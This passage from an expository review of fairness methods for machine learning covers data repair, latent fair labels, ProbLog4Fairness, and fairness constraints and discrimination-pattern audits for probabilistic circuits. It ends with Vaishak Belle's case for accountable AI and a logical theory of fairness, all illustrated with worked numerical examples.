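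British law creates similar difficulties. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods*, note that the UK Equality Act makes it unlawful, except in special cases, to change an outcome based on a protected attribute. Data protection law in the UK and the EU also requires organisations to justify collecting such attributes, and many do not collect them.

Sometimes a different attribute can define the groups. Feldman and colleagues point to a Texas law that admits the top 10% of every high school class to the University of Texas. The law compares students with others at their own school. Because schools differ in racial make-up, this can also reduce racial differences without anyone recording an applicant's race.

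### Deciding which part of a difference is unfair

Percentile equivalence removes the whole difference between the groups in each column it adjusts. That makes sense if the difference comes entirely from discrimination or faulty measurement and the aim is to undo it. But some of the difference may matter to the decision. In the salary example, people who earn 10 and 30 both get an adjusted value of 20, though the person who earns 10 is far less able to afford the repayments. A partial repair keeps some of the difference, but the user has to decide how much. In two other approaches, the user writes down how the data became biased, and the method then corrects for that.

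Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*, assume that behind each recorded label is a hidden fair label. They assume that the fair label is independent of the protected attribute, and that the recorded label depends only on the fair label and the protected attribute. They need the second assumption because many different hidden labels would otherwise fit the data equally well. They then train a probabilistic circuit, a relative of the SPN, to infer the fair label from everything else.

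In one of their simulations, half the people in each group have a favourable fair label. In the minority group, 80% of these people also have a favourable recorded label, as do 10% of those whose fair label is unfavourable. In the majority group, the figures are 90% and 40%. The rates of favourable recorded labels are therefore 45% for the minority and 65% for the majority, even though the fair rates are equal. A favourable recorded label is also stronger evidence of a favourable fair label in the minority group, where the chance of one is 0.40 / 0.45 = 89%, than in the majority group, where it is 0.45 / 0.65 = 69%.

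On simulated data of this kind, Choi and colleagues predicted the fair labels about 17 percentage points more accurately than a logistic regression with a fairness constraint. The simulation satisfied their assumptions, so this was a favourable test. On German Credit, the results were too noisy to show which method was better. Choi and colleagues still assume that the groups have equal rates of favourable fair labels, so they treat the whole difference in outcomes as unfair, though they allow the other columns to differ between groups.

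Adriaensen and colleagues drop that requirement in ProbLog4Fairness. The user describes the bias in ProbLog, a programming language that attaches probabilities to logical rules. For example, a rule might be that lenders wrongly refuse 10% of applicants from poor neighbourhoods who could repay. A neural network estimates each applicant's chance of being able to repay, and the program uses the rules to calculate the chance that the biased record shows a loan. If the network gives Mary, who lives in a poor neighbourhood, an 80% chance of being able to repay, her chance of having received a loan is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If she was refused, there is still a 0.08 / 0.28 = 29% chance that she could have repaid. Training takes this into account, so the network does not learn to treat every refusal as proof that the applicant could not repay.

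The same approach can describe biased inputs, such as a count of days worked that penalises women for maternity leave. It can also describe historical bias, where past discrimination has affected both the inputs and the outcomes. For historical bias, Adriaensen and colleagues sometimes train on the biased data and correct the inputs only when making predictions, much as Varley and Belle did in technique 2. This works if the link between inputs and outcomes would be the same without the bias.

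In simulations where it was given the correct bias rates, ProbLog4Fairness came close to a model trained on unbiased data. When the groups' outcomes really differed, it removed only the part of the gap due to bias, whereas the competing fairness methods forced the groups' rates together. Adriaensen and colleagues also used data on 856 students whose real exam results were known. Earlier researchers had prompted people to be biased against male students, then asked them to guess who would pass. Trained on these guesses, ProbLog4Fairness predicted the real results better than the other fairness methods. Those methods scored higher only when their predictions were compared with the biased guesses.

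Adriaensen and colleagues list Varley and Belle's paper among earlier attempts to combine logic with machine learning for fairness. They summarize only its residual method and say it removes the dependencies on the protected attribute, although it does not remove all of them.

ProbLog4Fairness needs more information than either of Varley and Belle's methods. The user must know how often each kind of bias occurs, or estimate it from a small sample that has both biased and unbiased labels. Small errors in these rates did little harm in the simulations. But the rates cannot simply be learned along with the classifier, because different combinations of bias and true outcomes can fit the same records equally well.

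## Constraining and auditing the model, and Belle's case for accountability

Adjusting a dataset before training does not guarantee that the resulting classifier will be fair. Nikil Selvam, Guy Van den Broeck and YooJung Choi give an example in *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits*. They repaired the COMPAS records to varying degrees using Feldman and colleagues' percentile method, learned a probabilistic circuit from each version, and counted each circuit's discrimination patterns. A discrimination pattern is a set of known facts about a person such that adding a protected attribute to them changes the model's prediction by more than a set amount.

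| Degree of repair | Demographic parity gap | Patterns with a shift above 0.05 | Patterns with a shift above 0.1 | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.183 | 3,866 | 1,761 | 0.372 |
| 0.5 | 0.061 | 1,320 | 311 | 0.208 |
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 488 | 11 | 0.112 |
| 0.95 | 0.019 | 659 | 64 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 894 | 74 | 0.176 |
| Full | 0.022 | 578 | 34 | 0.123 |

The repair removed most of the gap between groups but left hundreds of patterns. More repair did not always help, since the largest shift doubled when the repair level rose from 0.9 to 0.95. Some of this variation may come from learning a new circuit each time. The repair also leaves the information in combinations of columns.

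One can instead work on the model itself. If the model is tractable, one can build a fairness condition into its training or search the trained model for unfair predictions.

### Building a constraint into the network

Papantonis and Belle (2020), in *On Constraint Definability in Tractable Probabilistic Models*, worked out how to train an SPN so that an outcome y is equally likely in both groups:

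P(y = 1 | a = 0) = P(y = 1 | a = 1).

Multiplying out the denominators gives

P(y = 1, a = 1) P(a = 0) = P(y = 1, a = 0) P(a = 1).

An SPN computes each of these four probabilities from its weights and leaf values, so the condition becomes an equation in the network's parameters. In the example network, with home ownership as the outcome, the left side is 0.36 × 0.40 = 0.144 and the right side is 0.14 × 0.60 = 0.084, so the network violates the constraint.

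For a network this small, one can work out what training would have to change. Let w be the weight of part one, p₁ and p₂ the shares of people with a = 1 in the two parts, and q₁ and q₂ the rates of home ownership. The difference between the two sides is

w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂) = 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06.

It is zero only if the two parts have the same rate of home ownership or the same mix of groups, or if one part has no weight. Setting home ownership to 0.50 in both parts would satisfy the constraint and keep the overall rate. But if the network also included income, home ownership would be independent of income too. A larger network has more ways to satisfy the constraint while keeping such relationships.

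Papantonis and Belle describe the equations as linear, which is true for each parameter taken separately when the model has one parameter for every combination of values. SPNs are designed to avoid needing that many parameters, and in the example the formula contains the quadratic term w(1 − w). Solving the equations for a real network may therefore be harder than the theorem suggests.

Training can use the equations as hard or soft constraints. With a hard constraint, the algorithm adjusts the parameters after every update so that they satisfy the equations again. With a soft constraint, it adds a penalty for violating them, with a weight the user chooses. Papantonis and Belle (2021) set out both procedures in *Closed-Form Results for Prior Constraints in Sum-Product Networks*. They think hard constraints are worth the extra work because a soft constraint does not guarantee that the final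 model satisfies the equations. They also extended the results to variables with more than two values. An outcome with m values and an attribute with k values give m(k − 1) equations, so a yes-or-no outcome and five ethnic groups give eight.

Their formula for the soft version also needs a small correction. It adds a multiple of the difference, which is 0.06 in the example but can be negative. An algorithm rewarded for lowering the difference would continue past zero and favour the other group. Penalising the square of the difference would prevent this.

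Neither paper reports an experiment, so it is unclear how much the constraints reduce accuracy or how well the projection step works in a large network. The results also cover only exact equalities, so they don't apply to rules that let two groups' rates differ by, say, five percentage points. Papantonis and Belle leave such inequalities to future work.

Also, the constraint applies only to the outcome as the SPN models it. Papantonis and Belle point out that their setting has no predicted variable ŷ on which to impose demographic parity, so they impose the analogous condition on y. The constraint would not affect a separate classifier trained on the original data.

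Even a lender who used the constrained SPN to make predictions could approve the groups at different rates. Suppose that half of group one have a steady job, and that 90% of those with a job and 10% of those without would repay. In group two, 80% have a steady job, and 60% of those with a job and 10% of those without would repay. Half of each group would repay, so the constraint holds. But a lender who approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying approves 50% of group one and 80% of group two.

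Papantonis and Belle also consider a stricter condition, under which the outcome must not depend on the protected attribute once all the other columns are known. This must hold for every combination of values in those columns, so a dataset with many columns requires a very large number of equations. The condition would also still allow proxies, since it restricts only what the attribute adds to the other columns. Another constraint, a causal one, requires that changing the attribute would not affect any other variable. To express it, the user must know which variables influence the attribute and assume that there are no hidden common causes.

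### Searching for discrimination patterns

In their audit method, Selvam and colleagues consider what happens when a decision-maker knows only some facts about a person. Let d be a favourable decision, k the facts already known (possibly none), and s the value of one or more protected attributes. Then s and k form a discrimination pattern if

|P(d | s, k) − P(d | k)| > δ,

where δ is a threshold that the auditor chooses. A model with no such patterns is δ-fair.

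If x = 1 is the favourable decision in the example network, a person about whom nothing is known has a 0.50 probability of receiving it. Learning that a = 0 lowers that probability to 0.35, and learning that a = 1 raises it to 0.60. The shifts are 0.15 and 0.10, so the network has two patterns at a threshold of 0.05 and none at 0.2.

Papantonis and Belle's constraint would remove both patterns, because it makes the outcome independent of the attribute when nothing else is known. It doesn't necessarily remove patterns that involve other facts. In the lender example, if the groups are equally large, someone with a steady job has a 71.5% chance of repaying, but learning the person's group changes this to 90% or 60%.

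Checking every possible pattern becomes slow as the number of columns grows. Each yes-or-no column can be "yes", "no" or unknown, so 13 columns allow 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, sets of facts. Selvam and colleagues start with no facts and add one at a time. At each step they calculate an upper limit on the shift that any further facts could produce, and if the limit is no higher than δ, they skip every extension of that set.

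To find the limit, they compute the highest and lowest probability of a favourable decision that additional facts could produce, both with and without the protected attribute. Suppose the range is 0.42 to 0.50 with the attribute and 0.45 to 0.52 without it. The shift can then be at most 0.52 − 0.42 = 0.10, so at a threshold of 0.1 the search can skip this branch. The true maximum may be smaller, because the two extremes may require different additional facts, but overestimating it never causes the search to miss a pattern. A search that finishes without finding a pattern proves that the circuit is δ-fair.

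Computing these limits efficiently requires a circuit with extra structure. For example, when all the facts about a person are known, at most one branch of each sum node may have a non-zero value. The example network doesn't meet this condition, since a home owner could come from either part. LearnSPN's clusters generally overlap in the same way, so this search would not directly apply to the networks that Varley and Belle trained. Selvam and colleagues used a different learning algorithm that produces circuits with the required structure.

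The exact search took 24 seconds to find the pattern with the largest shift in COMPAS, compared with 40 seconds for checking every possibility. It examined a little under half of the possibilities in COMPAS, but about three-quarters or more in two income datasets.

A faster method builds up sets of facts at random, favouring additions that produce a large shift. It needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, so it would also work on LearnSPN's networks. In ten minutes on one of the income datasets, it found 113,763 patterns with a shift above 0.05, while the exact search found 37,167. But random sampling cannot prove that a model has no patterns.

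Because 100,000 patterns are too many to read, Selvam and colleagues also look for a few that summarise the rest. In one COMPAS model with 1,164 patterns at a threshold of 0.1, a single pattern accounted for 512 of the others. In that pattern, learning that someone with a "low-medium" supervision level was also unmarried shifted the prediction by more than 0.1, whatever else one learned about them.

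Finding a pattern does not prove that the model is unfair, and this kind of audit can conflict with counterfactual fairness. In the red-car example, the fair premium was 3x − 6a. A driver with x = 5 pays 15 if a = 0 and 9 if a = 1, so learning the driver's group changes the price. A similar yes-or-no decision would count as a discrimination pattern, even though the premium is counterfactually fair. Selvam and colleagues leave interpreting the patterns to people who know the application. Their certificate also applies only to the circuit, so it is informative about the real population only if the circuit describes that population well.

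Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak take a related approach in *On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, published in January 2026. They change a person's protected attributes, keep all other facts the same, and record the largest change in the predicted probability. In the example network this is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. Across 14 datasets, they found that predictions were generally less accurate for people with larger changes. They suggest using an ordinary model for people whose predictions barely change, and keeping a fairness-constrained model, which may be less accurate, for the rest.

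The correlation may arise partly because predictions close to 0 or 1 are more often correct and harder to shift. The measure also doesn't detect proxies for protected attributes. On eight of the datasets, including German Credit, the protected attributes added nothing to the prediction once the other relevant columns were known, so everyone's score was zero. Antonucci and colleagues call this "fairness by design", but any model that leaves those attributes out would also score zero, however much it relied on proxies. They name probabilistic circuits as a practical option for extending the work from individuals to groups.

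### Belle's wider case

Belle sees fairness as one part of a larger problem. In *Tractable Probabilistic Models for Ethical AI*, the text of a conference keynote, Belle (2022) names three immediate ethical issues in machine learning: understanding how a model reaches its decisions, bias against certain groups, and assigning blame when a system does harm.

Belle agrees that people should be involved but argues that the common approach of having a person approve important decisions is not enough, because an action's importance may become clear only from its consequences, when it is too late to intervene. Belle therefore wants systems that can reason about their options and report which beliefs and observations led to an action.

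Two research traditions each provide part of what this requires. Researchers in knowledge representation have developed formal accounts of belief, intention and cause, but these mostly leave open how a system would acquire its knowledge, and reasoning with them can take too much computation. Machine learning acquires knowledge from data but mostly deals with single classifications. Belle proposes combining the two through tractable models, because programs can learn such models from data and translate certain logical languages into them. ProbLog4Fairness is a more recent example of combining logic with learning.

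Belle's work with Lewis Hammond applies the idea to blame. An expert describes which actions can cause which outcomes, and a program learns from data how likely the outcomes are and how people value them. It uses the resulting model to calculate how blameworthy an action is.

Belle considers the work on blame richer than the fairness work with Varley because it represents people and their actions. The fairness work, in Belle's words, "simply provides a way to accomplish de-biasing", and is closer to mainstream fairness research because it does not model the users or their surroundings. Even the work on blame does not explain how the actions came about or what role they play when several people are involved. Belle notes that richer logics can represent these things, but they bring back the problems of slow reasoning and of where the knowledge comes from.

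In the keynote, Belle also acknowledges limits that better models would not remove. Belle doubts that abstract models can easily take in cultural and political context, and warns that collecting data can reinforce privilege. Belle adds that researchers still have to work out which decisions to automate, which to leave to people, and who is accountable for them. Belle hopes the programme will provide some additional protection, control and explanation, but does not present it as a solution to these problems.

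### A logical theory of fairness

In his 2023 paper on a logical theory of fairness, Belle studies decisions that take several steps. The theory uses the epistemic situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world and what an agent knows at each point. For example, fairness through unawareness requires that the agent not know anyone's protected attribute at any step on the way to its goal.

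Belle's main example is a company with one man and one woman. Employees get a loan if the manager approves it. They get a high salary if they are eligible and the manager promotes them, and nothing can change a person's eligibility. The man is eligible and the woman is not. The agent knows who is eligible but does not know anyone's sex.

Belle tests counterfactual fairness by deleting the fact about a person's sex, inserting the opposite, and checking that the same actions still achieve the goal. Promoting the man gives him a high salary whichever sex is recorded, so the decision passes, even though no woman at the company is eligible or can become eligible. Promoting both employees also satisfies Belle's version of equality of opportunity, because every eligible person gets a high salary.

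Belle's conclusion that counterfactual fairness can miss a systemic imbalance depends on how one imagines the change of sex. Belle changes the man's sex and leaves his eligibility as it was, whereas Kusner and colleagues would recompute everything that sex influences. If the company considers people eligible because they are men, he would have been ineligible as a woman, and his promotion would fail their test. So the example mainly shows that the test can miss the imbalance when the theory leaves out the link between sex and eligibility.

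Belle's remedy is to require equity in eligibility itself. Strong equity means everyone in both groups is eligible, and weak equity means each group has at least one eligible person. If weak equity fails, the agent must set aside the existing facts about eligibility and find a plan that works without them. In a version of the example where the manager can make people eligible, the plan is to make both employees eligible and then promote them. But weak equity is a low standard for a large company, because one eligible woman among thousands of employees would be enough.

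Belle writes that the theory is "not (yet) probabilistic", so it cannot express a policy of approving 30% of each group. Demographic parity instead becomes the requirement that every man and every woman gets the loan. The theory also recognises a proxy only if it reveals the protected attribute with certainty. For example, if everyone who attended a particular boys' school is male, knowing that someone went there reveals his sex. Home ownership in the example network would not count as a proxy, because it only raises the probability that a = 1 from 0.60 to 0.72. Varley and Belle designed their method to find statistical links like this one, so the logical theory cannot yet replace it. Belle names a probabilistic version as the next step.

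Belle's more recent papers develop the ideas about explanation and blame in the same kind of logic. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle 2025, first presented in 2023) treats an explanation as a sequence of actions. This suits cases where a decision depends on several earlier steps, such as a promotion that requires someone to become eligible first. The account distinguishes what is true from what the agent knows, and lets a user correct the agent's model or suggest changes to its plan. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025), which Belle co-wrote, defines when something in a history of actions counts as a cause of the goal that the history achieved.
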